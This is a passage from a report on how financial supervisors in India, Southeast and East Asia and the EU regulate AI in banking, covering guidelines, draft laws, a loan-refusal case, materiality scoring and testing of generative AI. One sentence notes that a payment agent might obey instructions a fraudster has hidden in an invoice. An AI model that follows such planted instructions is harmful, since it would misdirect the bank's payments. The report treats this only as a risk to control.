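The RBI's December guidance refers to the FREE-AI report, and the two overlap on board oversight, validation and human control. The July draft, described in ANI's *RBI's New Data Governance Rules for Banks, NBFCs* (2026), takes up another of the committee's themes by asking firms to set up a board-level data governance committee.

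By contrast, the guidance that EconoTimes describes contains no scheme for reporting AI incidents, no leniency for first errors and no fund for shared computing. A lender whose model fails therefore cannot count on the committee's tolerant approach. The RBI has said that further AI-specific requirements may follow but has given no timetable.

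## Sector guidance and general AI laws: Southeast and East Asia

Singapore, Hong Kong and India have no general AI law, so a bank there looks mainly to its financial supervisor for rules on AI. Elsewhere in Asia a bank may answer to two authorities for the same system. The region had three arrangements in December 2026:

- **Sector guidance with no general AI law.** Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines belong here, though Thailand has a draft law.
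- **Sector guidance beneath a general AI law.** South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and Vietnam have passed such laws, and their financial supervisors add guidance for the firms they license.
- **State rules on AI services.** China has no general AI law, but a bank that offers an AI service to the public must follow the same state rules as a technology company, as well as those of its financial regulators.

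| Jurisdiction | General AI law | Main financial document on AI | Legal force of the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | Draft | Bank of Thailand guidelines, Sept 2025 | Supervisory expectation |
| Malaysia | None | Central bank discussion paper, Aug 2025 | None; consultation |
| Indonesia | None | AI governance guidance for banks, Apr 2025 | Supervisory expectation |
| Philippines | None | Central bank rules in preparation | None yet |
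| Japan | In force since 2025, without penalties | Financial Services Agency discussion paper, Mar 2025 | None; discussion |
| South Korea | In force since Jan 2026 | Financial Services Commission guidelines | Supervisory expectation |
| Taiwan | In force since Jan 2026, without penalties | Financial Supervisory Commission guidelines, June 2024 | Supervisory expectation |
| Vietnam | In force since Mar 2026 | Central bank draft circular, 2026 | Draft |
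| China | None, but binding rules on AI services | Data security measures for banks and insurers, Dec 2024 | Binding |

### The Bank of Thailand's guidelines

The Bank of Thailand, the country's central bank, issued guidelines on AI risk on 12 September 2025. They cover commercial banks, payment firms and the state-owned banks that Thai law calls special financial institutions, according to a summary by the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, *Thailand Issues AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Service Providers* (2025). Brokers and insurers have other supervisors. A bank should apply the guidelines to AI it has bought as well as AI it has built.

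Thailand's central bank had published draft AI guidelines in June. According to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Drafts AI Risk Management Guidelines For Financial Service Providers* (2025), the draft defined AI as systems that mimic human intelligence, including generative AI and AI agents, and excluded software that follows fixed rules. It would therefore not have covered a bank's automatic rule rejecting everyone who earned less than 15,000 baht a month, but it would have covered a machine-learning model that rejected the same people. Inspectors can apply this distinction fairly easily, but it makes little difference to the applicants, who are rejected either way.

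The guidelines have two parts. The first, on governance, makes the board and senior managers accountable for decisions and operations that involve AI. They should adopt a policy on its use, name the people responsible for its risks, and decide how much risk the firm will accept. The policy should align with a recognised framework, such as MAS's FEAT principles. Firms should also build their own expertise and avoid relying on AI so heavily that a failure would interrupt the business. For example, a bank that dismissed most of its loan officers after automating credit decisions might have to stop lending if the model failed.

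Human oversight should increase with the risk and impact of the decision. The central bank gives particular weight to strategic functions and to dealings with customers, such as approving a loan or opening an account. Customers should know when they are dealing with AI and be able to reach the firm's staff.

The second part covers development and security. Firms should check that training data are accurate, current, plentiful and varied, and prevent the data from leaking. They should choose accuracy measures and test the system against them before and after launch. They should also document a model's inputs, outputs and parameters so that its results can be explained. Documenting these is much easier for a scorecard than for a vendor's language model, whose parameters the bank usually cannot see.

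For generative AI, the central bank also wants specific measures against hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. It mentions retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up passages in a chosen set of documents and bases its answer on them, and prompt engineering, the careful wording of a model's instructions. Firms should also use established lists of AI-specific threats to defend their systems against attack.

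### What changed from the draft, and whether the guidelines bind

The consultation ran from 12 to 30 June 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bank of Thailand closes consultation on draft Policy on Risk Management* (2025). Two of the later changes gave firms more flexibility. The draft required human oversight to be part of the decision whenever a firm used AI in a strategic function or with customers, but the final text bases the amount of oversight on the risk. The final text also replaces customers' option to disable or bypass AI features with an option to contact staff.

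The second change matters to customers because a loan applicant who can bypass the AI gets a decision from a person, while one who can only contact staff may reach a call-centre employee who reads out the decision but cannot change it. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *Thailand Issues New AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2025) described the final text as encouraging an opt-out from AI, but Tilleke & Gibbins's more detailed account does not support this, so customers probably cannot count on having that option.

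The final text is also more specific about generative AI. It names techniques against hallucinations, whereas the draft, according to the same law firm, called only for measures. This helps small payment firms that do not know where to start, but it could also encourage firms to install a document search and consider the problem solved, even though a model can still misread the passage it finds.

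The US-ASEAN Business Council, whose members include American companies operating in Thailand, calls the Bank of Thailand's AI guidelines voluntary. Thales' *Bank of Thailand AI Risk Management Guidelines*, a brochure from a company that sells security products, gives the document's official label as "Policy Guideline". The central bank issues binding rules as notifications under its statutory powers, so a policy guideline is not binding by itself.

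The guidelines supplement the central bank's existing requirements on information technology, outside suppliers, data and the treatment of customers, some of which are binding notifications. If a bank's chatbot misleads borrowers about interest rates, the central bank can apply its fair-treatment rules and use the AI guidelines to judge whether the bank took reasonable care. The guidelines are therefore a supervisory expectation, much like MAS's, but without a published timetable for compliance.

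### The Thai securities regulator's handbook

Thailand's Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises brokers and fund managers, gives them much more detailed guidance. It first published an AI framework in December 2023 and expanded it in August 2026 as the *Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework and Handbook* (2026). The SEC describes the handbook as the result of its studies, meant to help firms recognise risks and use AI suitably, and warns that firms that neglect those risks may be liable under other laws.

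The handbook divides responsibility among three roles. A developer designs or controls the core of a model. A customiser adapts an existing model, connects it to other systems or sets limits on what it may do. A user applies the model. The customiser role is useful because many brokers neither build a model nor use one unchanged. A broker that connects a purchased language model to its clients' portfolios makes choices that can harm those clients, even if it has never trained a model.

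The appendices set out a 12-step impact assessment for firms and provide forms for an AI inventory, an incident report and a supplier review. They include two worked examples, a simple tool that summarises documents and a high-risk system that supports automated trading. They also cover "AI-washing", or exaggerating a product's use of AI to attract investors.

The SEC is particularly concerned about many firms using similar models trained on the same data. When bad news arrives, the models may all sell at once, buyers may disappear, and prices can collapse within minutes. The SEC's remedies are explainable models and human involvement at the final step. Human involvement is difficult in automated trading because a person cannot approve hundreds of orders a second. A trader can set limits and stop the system, but that would not help much if each broker's model worked properly on its own and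 the danger came from their combined trades.

One appendix to the handbook lists questions to help firms prepare for a "supervisory dialogue". Although the handbook is voluntary, brokers will want to have answers to the questions their supervisor is likely to ask.

### Thailand's draft AI law

In July 2026 the Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA), part of the digital ministry, consulted on a draft of Thailand's first general AI law. Santirongyuth, Anurukwongkul and colleagues (2026) reported that the draft applies to developers, providers, deployers and platform operators, including those abroad. It bans some uses of AI, imposes duties on high-risk ones, and requires operators to disclose certain AI-generated content.

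Credit scoring may well fall outside the high-risk class in Thailand's draft AI act, because finance is not among the fields from which the government could designate high-risk systems by royal decree. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Releases New Draft Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) lists those fields as national security, health, the environment, energy, telecommunications, transport and public utilities. The draft could still apply to banks through a separate power to require registration or a licence for certain AI systems, or through a ban on AI that causes unfair, large-scale discrimination by processing irrelevant data.

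Tun-atiruj (2026), in *Thailand draft AI bill blends EU-inspired framework with Thai regulatory approach*, described Thailand's draft AI law as relying heavily on sector regulators and later decrees. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Thailand's Proposed AI Law* (2026) noted that the draft does not clearly name a single AI regulator and expected sector regulators to write requirements for their own industries. Under that arrangement, the Bank of Thailand's guidelines would probably remain the main AI guidance for banks and might gain legal force.

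The general regulator would in some ways be weaker than the central bank. It would need a minister's approval and a court order to suspend an AI service, whereas the Bank of Thailand can order a bank to correct its operations without going to court. The regulator's fines would range from 1 million to 5 million baht (up to about $150,000).

Customers would gain mainly from strict liability, which would make a firm pay for damage its AI causes even if it was not negligent. The only exceptions would be force majeure, harm caused by the victim's own conduct, and harm caused by obeying an official order. Rajah & Tann Asia expected the law to pass and come into force within six to 24 months. ETDA was still promoting the draft in November, according to Post Today's *เปิดแนวทางธรรมาภิบาล AI ในอุตสาหกรรมต่างๆ จากต่างประเทศมาถึงไทย* (2026).

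### Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines

Bank Negara Malaysia, the central bank, published a discussion paper on AI in August 2025 and took comments until October. It did not propose a separate code for AI. It considered that its existing rules on technology, outsourcing and fair treatment already apply, and it asked firms where those rules were unclear or insufficient. Malaysian banks must therefore work out for themselves how their existing duties apply to AI.

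Those older duties have considerable force. Bank Negara marks each paragraph of its policy documents with an "S" for a standard, which is binding, or a "G" for guidance, which is not. This avoids the confusion that arises elsewhere, where lawyers have to infer a document's force from its title. A bank whose AI system fails because of poor technology controls may have broken a binding standard even though no rule mentions AI.

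Indonesia's main financial supervisor, the Financial Services Authority (OJK), issued guidance on AI governance for banks in April 2025. The guidance covers a system's life from planning to retirement and is a supervisory expectation, not a regulation. OJK's earlier code of ethics for financial technology firms, from December 2023, includes a demand that is unusual for the region: AI should be consistent with Pancasila, the five founding principles of the Indonesian state, which include social justice and belief in one God. An inspector would find it hard to test a credit model against these principles, though social justice could support an objection to a model that excludes poor districts.

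OJK has set more concrete rules for credit scores. A December 2024 regulation requires companies that score borrowers with alternative data, such as telephone bills or online purchases, to hold an OJK licence. OJK can therefore inspect both the company that produces the score and the lender that uses it. Many supervisors can oversee such companies only through their clients.

The Philippines has made the least progress of the three. Its central bank, the Bangko Sentral ng Pilipinas, has been preparing rules on the ethical use of AI. A finance columnist in BusinessWorld expected that firms might have to sort their services by risk, assess their impact and strengthen human oversight where bias is likely. The columnist also thought a requirement to keep a person in the loop would be an interesting test for firms. Banks cannot safely base their plans on these expectations.

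In the meantime, the closest thing to AI rules for Philippine banks comes from the National Privacy Commission. In December 2024 it issued an advisory on how the country's data protection law applies to AI that processes personal data in any sector. Unusually, the advisory treats AI-washing as a question of fairness towards the people whose data the system uses. It does not cover the financial soundness of a model, such as whether a credit model could lose the bank a great deal of money.

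### Japan and the risk of doing nothing

Japan's parliament passed a general AI law in May 2025, and it came fully into force that September. Its purpose is to promote AI research and use. Businesses are supposed to cooperate with government policy, but the law contains no penalties, so in practice a Japanese bank is in much the same position as one in a country without a general AI law.

Japan's Financial Services Agency, which supervises banks, insurers and securities firms, published a discussion paper on AI in March 2025. Like most supervisors, the agency discussed what could go wrong if firms use AI. It also warned of a "risk of inaction", because firms that fall behind in the technology may eventually be unable to offer good financial services.

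The argument is stronger in Japan than in most places because the working-age population is shrinking. A regional bank that cannot recruit enough staff may have to close branches or take longer to process loans. A tool that drafts credit memos could let such a bank keep serving small businesses.

It is less clear that a supervisor needs to address slow adoption. A bank that adopts useful technology too slowly loses customers and profits, so its shareholders already have reason to complain. By contrast, the harm from a badly tested model often falls on borrowers, who have no influence over the bank. Managers may also use the agency's warning to hurry a project past their own validators.

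The agency chose to remove uncertainty rather than order firms to adopt AI. Most of the 130 financial institutions it surveyed in late 2024 already used AI in some form. The agency planned no immediate new regulation and wanted to discuss with firms where existing rules left them unsure. This seems reasonable if firms are holding back for fear of breaking a rule, but it will do little for those that lack money or skilled staff.

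### South Korea's financial guidelines under the AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. It sets stricter duties for "high-impact" AI, which it defines by a list of fields. One field covers judgments that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, and the legislators gave hiring and loan screening as examples. An AI system that decides whether somebody gets a personal loan is therefore a clear candidate for the high-impact category.

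An operator of high-impact AI must manage its risks, plan how to explain the system's results as far as technically possible, protect users, arrange human oversight and keep documents. The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces these duties, and an operator can ask it to confirm whether a system is high-impact.

A bank's model may fall outside this regime for two reasons. The ministry gives considerable weight to whether a person takes part in the final decision, so a bank could argue that its model only advises a loan officer. The Act also places its duties on businesses that provide AI or services based on it, not on those that only use AI in their own work. Korean civil society groups have objected that this could leave out hospitals, employers and banks, even though they make decisions about people.

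The financial authorities had started earlier. The Financial Services Commission, which makes financial policy, issued its first AI guidelines in 2021 and later revised them into a single text based on seven principles. One is that AI should support people's work and people should remain responsible for the outcome. The Financial Supervisory Service, which carries out inspections, prepared a risk management framework to accompany the guidelines.

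The guidelines now explain how a financial institution can meet duties that partly come from the Act. Under the Act, equivalent measures that a firm takes under other laws can count towards its high-impact duties, which should save banks from duplicating work. Following the guidelines is not enough by itself, since they are not law, but they can cover more than the Act does. If the ministry decides that a bank's model is not high-impact because an officer signs off each loan, the financial inspectors can still ask how the model was tested and whether the officer reads the files.

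### Taiwan and Vietnam

Taiwan's Financial Supervisory Commission issued guidelines on AI in June 2024, a year and a half before the legislature passed a general AI law in December 2025. The guidelines, which are non-binding administrative guidance, divide an AI system's life cycle into four stages: planning and design, data collection, model building and validation, and deployment and monitoring. Under the guidelines, firms should adjust their controls to the level of risk, considering factors such as whether the AI deals directly with customers. The general law sets out principles and leaves detailed rules to the authorities for each sector, so it has changed little for banks so far.

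Vietnam was the first country in Southeast Asia to pass a dedicated AI law, which took effect in March 2026 and regulates systems according to risk. The State Bank of Vietnam, the central bank, proposed stricter rules for banks in a draft circular. DTiNews' *State Bank of Vietnam tightens rules on AI in banking* reports that banks would have to tell customers before deploying AI tools such as chatbots, and assign staff to review complaints about decisions based on AI. The circular would also bar them from using AI to exploit a customer's age, disability or financial hardship when marketing products. If it is adopted in this form, Vietnamese customers will have a firmer right to a human review than Thai customers have under the Bank of Thailand's guidelines.

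### China's two sets of rules

China regulates many AI services directly. In 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and six other bodies issued binding measures on generative AI. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they cover a chatbot on a bank's website but not an internal tool for drafting credit memos. For the chatbot, the bank has to follow rules on content, training data and personal information, and may have to register the service before launch.

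Some of these rules have little to do with finance. For example, a bank's chatbot must not produce content that endangers national security, even if customers use it only to ask about mortgages. The bank can reduce the risk of a violation by restricting the chatbot to banking topics.

China's National Financial Regulatory Administration, which supervises banks and insurers, added its own requirements in its data security measures of December 2024. A firm that uses AI in its business must explain how data affect the decisions, monitor the outputs, and have an alternative ready in case it must withdraw the system. These requirements resemble the supervisory expectations of Singapore and Hong Kong, but they are binding.

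### One refused loan under three systems

Credit decisions are a useful test because, as Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues report in *Regulating AI in the financial sector*, financial institutions increasingly use AI to score borrowers, value collateral and assess unstructured information from many sources.

Suppose a self-employed delivery rider applies to a bank for a personal loan of 100,000 baht (about $3,000). The bank's model examines her account history and recommends refusal. A loan officer confirms the refusal, but he handles 200 applications in an eight-hour day, or less than two and a half minutes each. The bank's letter to her mentions only its "credit criteria". She has never missed a payment, and she suspects that the model penalises irregular income.

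The officer makes the case hard. Formally a person made the decision, but in practice he almost always agrees with the model.

| | Thailand | South Korea | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the credit decision is classed | A use that needs human oversight in proportion to its risk | High-impact, unless the officer's role takes it out of the class | High-risk |
| Who may inspect the bank | Bank of Thailand | Financial Supervisory Service; Ministry of Science and ICT under the AI Basic Act | Usually the national financial supervisor |
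| What the rider may demand | Notice that the bank uses AI, and contact with staff | An explanation and a new assessment, if the evaluation was automated | An explanation and a review by a person |
| Penalty | None for departing from the guidelines; orders or sanctions if the bank breaks binding rules | Up to 30 million won under the AI Basic Act, plus any sanctions under financial law | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover under the AI Act |
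| Position in December 2026 | Guidelines in effect | Act in force, with a grace period for fines | AI Act duties for credit scoring apply from December 2027; other rights already apply |

**Thailand.** Under the guidelines, the bank should tell the rider that it uses AI and let her speak to its staff. They give her no right to a new decision. If the bank refused her because of her record at the credit bureau, a separate law entitles her to know this and to check the record. That will not help if the record is accurate and the problem is how the model treats irregular income. Unlike Europe's, Thailand's data protection law gives no general right to contest automated decisions.

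The Bank of Thailand could still examine the lender. Its inspectors might ask whether an officer with 200 files a day can oversee each loan decision adequately, and how often he disagrees with the model. If he overruled it twice in 4,000 cases, the lender would struggle to call his review meaningful control. The central bank could then criticise the arrangement and expect changes.

The draft AI law would give the rider another way to seek compensation. Suppose she borrows 100,000 baht from a moneylender at 5% a month, without compounding, and repays everything after a year. She pays 60,000 baht in interest. If the bank would have charged 25% a year, or 25,000 baht, its refusal cost her 35,000 baht. Strict liability would spare her from proving that the bank was negligent. She would probably still have to show that a sound model would have approved her, which is difficult without access to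 the model, and a lawyer might cost more than she could recover.

**South Korea.** The rider's strongest rights come from the Credit Information Act, a financial law older than the AI Basic Act. It lets people ask whether a lender evaluated them by automated means and request an explanation of the result. They can also submit information in their favour, such as a clean repayment record, and ask the lender to correct errors and assess them again. The law defines an automated evaluation as one without staff involvement, so the lender may argue that the evaluation was not automated because an officer took part. The rider can answer that the officer only confirmed a score the computer had already produced.

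The AI Basic Act gives her less. Even if the bank counts as an operator and the model as high-impact, the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), so a large bank would have more to fear from the Financial Supervisory Service. The fine applies to failures such as not telling users about the AI or disobeying a government order, not to a wrong refusal. The government has also promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

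The EU AI Act classes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except when its purpose is to detect financial fraud. A bank cannot avoid this classification by adding a loan officer to the process. The Act exempts some listed systems that do not materially influence decisions, but never those that profile individuals, and credit models do this when they evaluate a person's financial reliability from personal data.

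The company that develops the model must manage its risks, use suitable data, document the model and design it so that people can oversee it. The bank that uses the model must assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants about it. Before first using the model, the bank must also assess how it may affect people's fundamental rights. A bank that builds its own model has both sets of duties. An applicant can ask for a clear explanation of the model's role and the main elements of the decision.

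These duties do not apply until 2 December 2027, but European borrowers already have other protections. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. So an officer's hurried confirmation would not necessarily defeat the rider's claim under data protection law. Since 20 November 2026, when a lender uses automated processing to assess borrowers, EU consumer credit rules have also given them the right to receive an explanation, state their view and have a person review the decision.

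Under the EU AI Act, the authority that already supervises a bank usually inspects its AI systems too. Banks in the EU and Thailand would therefore both have to explain their credit models mainly to a financial supervisor. The European supervisor could cite specific statutory duties and propose a much larger fine than the Thai supervisor, who would have more discretion over what good oversight requires.

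The rider's complaint would reveal little in any of the three systems about whether the model treats self-employed people unfairly. An inspector could compare thousands of applicants with similar repayment records and see whether the bank refuses the self-employed more often. The Bank of Thailand is expanding its capacity for checks of this general kind. Wong (2026), in *Bank of Thailand Deploys AI to Audit 3,600 Lenders*, reported that the central bank would use AI to protect borrowers from unfair loans. To find unfair refusals, however, it would also need data on people who never received a loan.

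## Risk materiality: how much control an AI use needs

The EU and South Korea decide by statute which uses of AI need the strictest controls. In Singapore, firms must decide this themselves by rating each use's risk materiality, meaning how much harm it could do. A firm that gets these ratings wrong may spend months validating a harmless tool and give a dangerous one only a brief review by a colleague.

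In its January 2026 response to MAS's draft guidelines, the trade association ASIFMA pointed out that the draft listed criteria for assessing materiality but did not define it. Without a definition, readers can easily confuse materiality with the probability of error, the complexity of the model, or a legal "high-risk" category.

A credit scorecard can have higher materiality than a tool that summarises internal meetings, even if it makes mistakes much less often. The summary tool may get something wrong in one summary out of 20, but usually the only consequence is that a colleague emails a correction. A scorecard that wrongly declines one applicant in 500 and handles 20,000 applications a month turns away 40 people each month who should have had a loan.

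Complexity describes how hard a model is to understand, regardless of how a firm uses it. The same language model can suggest slide titles or decide insurance claims. ASIFMA therefore objected that the draft used "model", "system" and "use case" interchangeably. It wanted firms to rate the use, since the harm depends on what the firm does with the model.

A firm's own rating of an AI use can also differ from its legal classification. The EU AI Act's high-risk list omits motor insurance pricing, but an insurer that sets every driver's premium with one model would be wise to rate that use as highly material.

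### Impact, complexity and reliance

In its November 2025 announcement of the draft, reproduced by Mondo Visione, MAS named impact, complexity and reliance as the three dimensions for these ratings. Waystone (2026) explained impact as the effect on customers, operations and compliance. The firm's reputation can suffer too. MAS warned in its information paper, *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), that wrong answers from a chatbot could bring complaints and bad press.

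In Waystone's summary, complexity covers opaque models and data problems. Reliance is how much the firm depends on the output, especially for critical decisions and customer outcomes. A bank relies heavily on a scorecard that declines applicants automatically, and much less on one that gives a loan officer a second opinion.

Under the draft, a firm would use a system's rating to decide how explainable the system had to be, according to Baker McKenzie. It might also consider how much the final decision depended on AI and how much it affected customers. The firm would also need contingency plans for high-risk uses, so that staff know what to do if they must turn a system off. ASIFMA asked MAS when a high-risk use needs a true "kill switch" and when a milder measure would do, such as slowing the system down or disabling one function.

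As Sanganeria described, the draft also distinguished inherent materiality, before any controls, from residual materiality, which remains after them. A firm needs both ratings. If it recorded only the residual rating, it could rate a payment agent as low-risk because of its strong controls, and later cite that rating as a reason to remove those controls.

### Scoring four uses

A firm still has to combine the three dimensions into one rating, and its choice of method can change the result. The table gives four uses at an imaginary bank, with scores from 1 (low) to 3 (high). The scores are illustrative and do not come from MAS.

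| Use | Impact | Complexity | Reliance | All three added | Highest score | Impact plus reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting summariser | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Simple credit scorecard that declines automatically | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| Chatbot that drafts replies for staff | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Payment agent | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 6 |

If the bank adds all three scores, the payment agent ranks first, the scorecard and chatbot tie for second, and the summariser ranks last. The tie is hard to defend because an employee can correct the chatbot's mistakes before they reach a customer, while nobody checks the scorecard's refusals. The scorecard ranks no higher than the chatbot only because it is simple. If the bank multiplied the scores instead, the chatbot would outrank the scorecard by 12 to 9.

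Taking the highest score is more cautious, because low scores elsewhere cannot offset a serious danger. But here all four uses get a 3, so the meeting summariser needs the same controls as the payment agent. Almost anything built on a large language model would score 3 for complexity, so a bank using this method would have to apply its strictest controls nearly everywhere, and its staff would probably soon stop taking high ratings seriously.

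Dropping complexity moves the scorecard up to joint first with the payment agent and the chatbot down to third. The summariser stays last. If the bank has enough validators for only two of the four uses this year, it should now choose the agent and the scorecard. Simple addition gave it no basis for choosing between the scorecard and the chatbot.

However, the bank loses some useful information this way. Validators can inspect every weight in the scorecard but not in the agent, so the agent probably needs more testing. The bank could instead rank uses by impact and reliance, and break ties by complexity. The agent would then rank first, followed by the scorecard, the chatbot and the summariser.

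Any such ranking is only as accurate as its scores, which can go out of date. The chatbot scores 2 for reliance because staff are supposed to read its drafts. If they start sending the drafts unread, the score should rise to 3, even though the software hasn't changed.

### The industry's objections

ASIFMA reported that most of its members did not want complexity to be a primary dimension of the rating. They argued that it is a poor guide to harm, since a simple model can seriously affect clients while a complex internal tool may do little damage. They also thought it would become less useful as AI advances, particularly if MAS treated every AI agent as complex. ASIFMA wanted the rating to be based on impact and reliance, with complexity as a secondary factor. The OCC and the Reserve Bank of India have since taken a similar view of simple systems that can do serious harm.

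The best argument for keeping complexity in the rating is that a firm has to estimate impact before it has seen the system fail. This is fairly easy for a scorecard, which can only approve or decline. It is harder for a payment agent, which might pay the wrong supplier, pay the right one twice, or follow instructions that a fraudster has hidden in an invoice. High complexity is therefore a sign that the impact score may be too low. This is a good reason to raise the rating of a complex system, but it doesn't justify lowering a rating because a system is simple.

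Tan says that, under the final guidelines, firms should assess how best to meet the expectations given the nature and scale of their AI use. So a firm can probably give complexity less weight if it can explain its method to an inspector.

ASIFMA wanted minimal obligations for low-impact internal tools, such as the IT helpdesk bots and contract review software that the draft gave as examples. It also found the exclusions unclear. The draft seemed to require only basic policies where AI was not an integrated part of the business, but a footnote suggested that controls over the AI life cycle might still apply.

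MAS can reply that a firm cannot know a tool is low-risk until somebody has assessed it. Internal tools can also do great harm. No client saw the value-at-risk model in JPMorgan's London Whale case, yet it allowed the bank's traders to increase their positions. ASIFMA accepted part of this point, since it wanted the distinction between internal and client-facing tools to inform the risk rating but not decide it automatically. A tool's use can also change. A helpdesk bot that only answers questions this year may be resetting passwords next year, which would make it a way into the bank's systems.

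MAS kept the broad scope. CNA reported that firms are responsible for third parties' AI in the services they deliver, so MAS also seems to have rejected ASIFMA's request to cover only AI that a firm procures and not AI that suppliers use in their own work.

ASIFMA's third objection was that recording full details of every use, model and supplier's feature in the inventory would be an "immense operational burden" and could discourage firms from adopting AI. ASIFMA proposed full records for higher-risk uses and minimal details for the rest, as in MAS's existing rules on outsourcing and technology risk.

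Suppose a bank has 2,000 AI uses, and a full inventory entry for each takes two hours a year to write and keep up to date. The inventory then takes 4,000 hours a year, or the work of a little over two people. If 1,800 of the uses are low-risk and need only a 15-minute entry, the total falls to 850 hours. A large bank can manage either figure, but a small broker may have nobody to spare, even with fewer uses. Delay may be a bigger problem than the hours if staff have to wait for approval before they try a new tool.

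Even the smallest uses are worth listing because a bank may need the list in a hurry. If a supplier announces that a model has been misreading dates for a month, the bank has to find every team that used it. Short entries are enough for this, so ASIFMA's proposal is reasonable as long as the minimal details include the name of the underlying model.

ASIFMA had also asked MAS to consider more time or a phased start, and mentioned the inventory as one possible area for phasing. MAS phased the guidelines but put the inventory in the first phase. ASIFMA's members disagreed over whether MAS should produce an inventory template, because some feared it would become prescriptive.

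### When small uses add up

Rating each use separately can hide a large risk. A bank might have 200 minor tools, such as meeting summarisers and search assistants, that all run on the same language model, and rate each one low-risk. If one tool fails, its users can do the work by hand, but a failure of the model could stop all 200 at once.

If a bank has 200 AI tools and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year, the bank should expect two failures a year on average, whether or not the tools share a model. If the failures are independent, ten or more would happen in the same year only about once in 25,000 years. If every failure comes from a shared model, the bank will have no failures in 99 years out of 100 and 200 at once in the other. The bank can easily cope with two broken tools but may not cope with 200.

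If each of 200 tools saves five employees half an hour a day, losing all of them creates 500 hours of extra work a day, enough to occupy more than 60 people full-time. A faulty update that makes the model behind them occasionally drop the word "not" could be worse than an outage, because the errors would spread through loan files, complaint records and legal notes before anyone noticed a pattern. A reviewer who looked at any single tool would still be right to rate it as low-risk.

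The bank cannot solve this by adding up the ratings. Two hundred summarisers that each score 5 would total 1,000, but they are not 111 times as dangerous as the payment agent, which scores 9. The total would also be the same even if the summarisers ran on 200 different models, which would leave little to worry about.

In MAS's draft, whether a firm needed a dedicated committee depended on its overall exposure to AI risk, and MAS asked in the consultation how firms should assess that exposure. ASIFMA argued at length against making the committee mandatory but did not suggest a way to measure the exposure.

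ASIFMA asked whether a firm should list several AI agents separately if they run on one system, and worried that separate entries would make the inventory unmanageable. But a single entry could hide how many parts of the business depend on that system. One brief entry for each use, with a field for the underlying model, would probably work better. According to Sanganeria's account of the draft, an inventory should record dependencies, among other details, so a firm could sort its list by model and see which models support the most uses.

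A bank could then give each widely used model its own rating, based on what would happen if every use of the model failed on the same day or if the model gave subtly wrong answers for a month. The bank with 200 minor tools might well rate its shared model high, and could respond by testing every update centrally and keeping a second model ready. It would not have to validate each summariser as strictly as a payment agent. This approach works within one firm, but a firm's inventory cannot show how many other banks depend on the same supplier.

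Small risks can also add up when one system passes its output to another. If three agents work in sequence and each handles 98% of cases correctly, the whole chain gets only about 94% right (0.98³), assuming that errors are independent and no later agent corrects them. ASIFMA asked MAS for guidance on how risks amplify through such chains. Until MAS provides it, a firm can rate the whole chain as one use, based on what its last step does. Even an agent that only extracts an amount from an invoice needs strict controls if the last agent in the chain pays that amount.

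## Testing and explaining generative AI

A firm that gives an AI system a high materiality rating must test it strictly, but the rating does not specify what to test. For a credit scorecard, testers can follow the routine that banks have used since 2011. That routine is based on the assumptions that a model has one purpose, that someone can check its output against what happened, and that the model stays the same between reviews. All three assumptions are less reliable for generative AI.

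### Purpose, outcome and stability

A bank can use one language model to summarise complaints, translate letters and answer questions about mortgages, but good results on one task are weak evidence of how well it will do the others. Customers will also soon ask a mortgage chatbot about subjects it was not launched to explain, such as divorce, tax and lost cards.

Generative AI's output is also harder to check. A summary of a 40-page loan file can be accurate in every sentence and still omit the most important clause. Two experienced credit officers may disagree about whether the summary is good enough. Computer code is easier to check because testers can run it and see whether it works.

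A language model's output can change without any decision by the bank. The supplier may update the model, and even the same version may answer the same question differently on different days. Developers can reduce this day-to-day variation by lowering the "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word. Khatchadourian and Franco, in *LLM Output Drift* (2025), tested how well this works on financial tasks. They ran five models 16 times under each set of conditions. With the temperature at zero, two small models gave the same output every time, but the largest was consistent in only 12.5% of runs. Database queries varied less than answers drawn from documents.

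Sixteen runs is a small sample, and a differently worded answer can be just as correct. Still, a bank that cannot reproduce an answer will struggle to investigate a customer's complaint about it.

In its response to MAS's draft guidelines, ASIFMA said they "still appear to rely on traditional machine learning assumptions", even though MAS had acknowledged AI agents. It asked MAS to focus on outcomes because prescriptive rules might soon be obsolete. The criticism is fair if inspectors expect banks to test a chatbot against something like a default rate. But even if MAS focuses on outcomes, a bank still has to decide what counts as a good outcome for a summary and how to measure it.

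### The model and the application

Suppose a customer asks a bank's chatbot what it costs to withdraw a fixed deposit early. The chatbot searches the bank's documents, passes the results and the bank's standing instructions to a language model, and filters the reply before showing it. If the search returns last year's fee table, the customer gets the wrong fee even though the model reads the table correctly.

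Validating the model alone would have missed this error. A bank therefore has to evaluate the complete application, including its prompts, documents, search and filters, much as Hong Kong's securities regulator already expects. Testing the parts separately still helps find the cause of a failure. Here the remedy is to delete an old document, and a better model would not have helped.

A model that often invents figures may be acceptable in an application that copies every figure from a database and uses the model only to write the surrounding sentences. A supplier's test results cannot show whether a bank's application is acceptable, because the supplier has not seen the bank's documents or instructions. The bank also has to treat changes to the prompt, the document collection or the filter as changes to the application, and repeat at least some of the tests after each one.

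### The banks' handbook on guardrails

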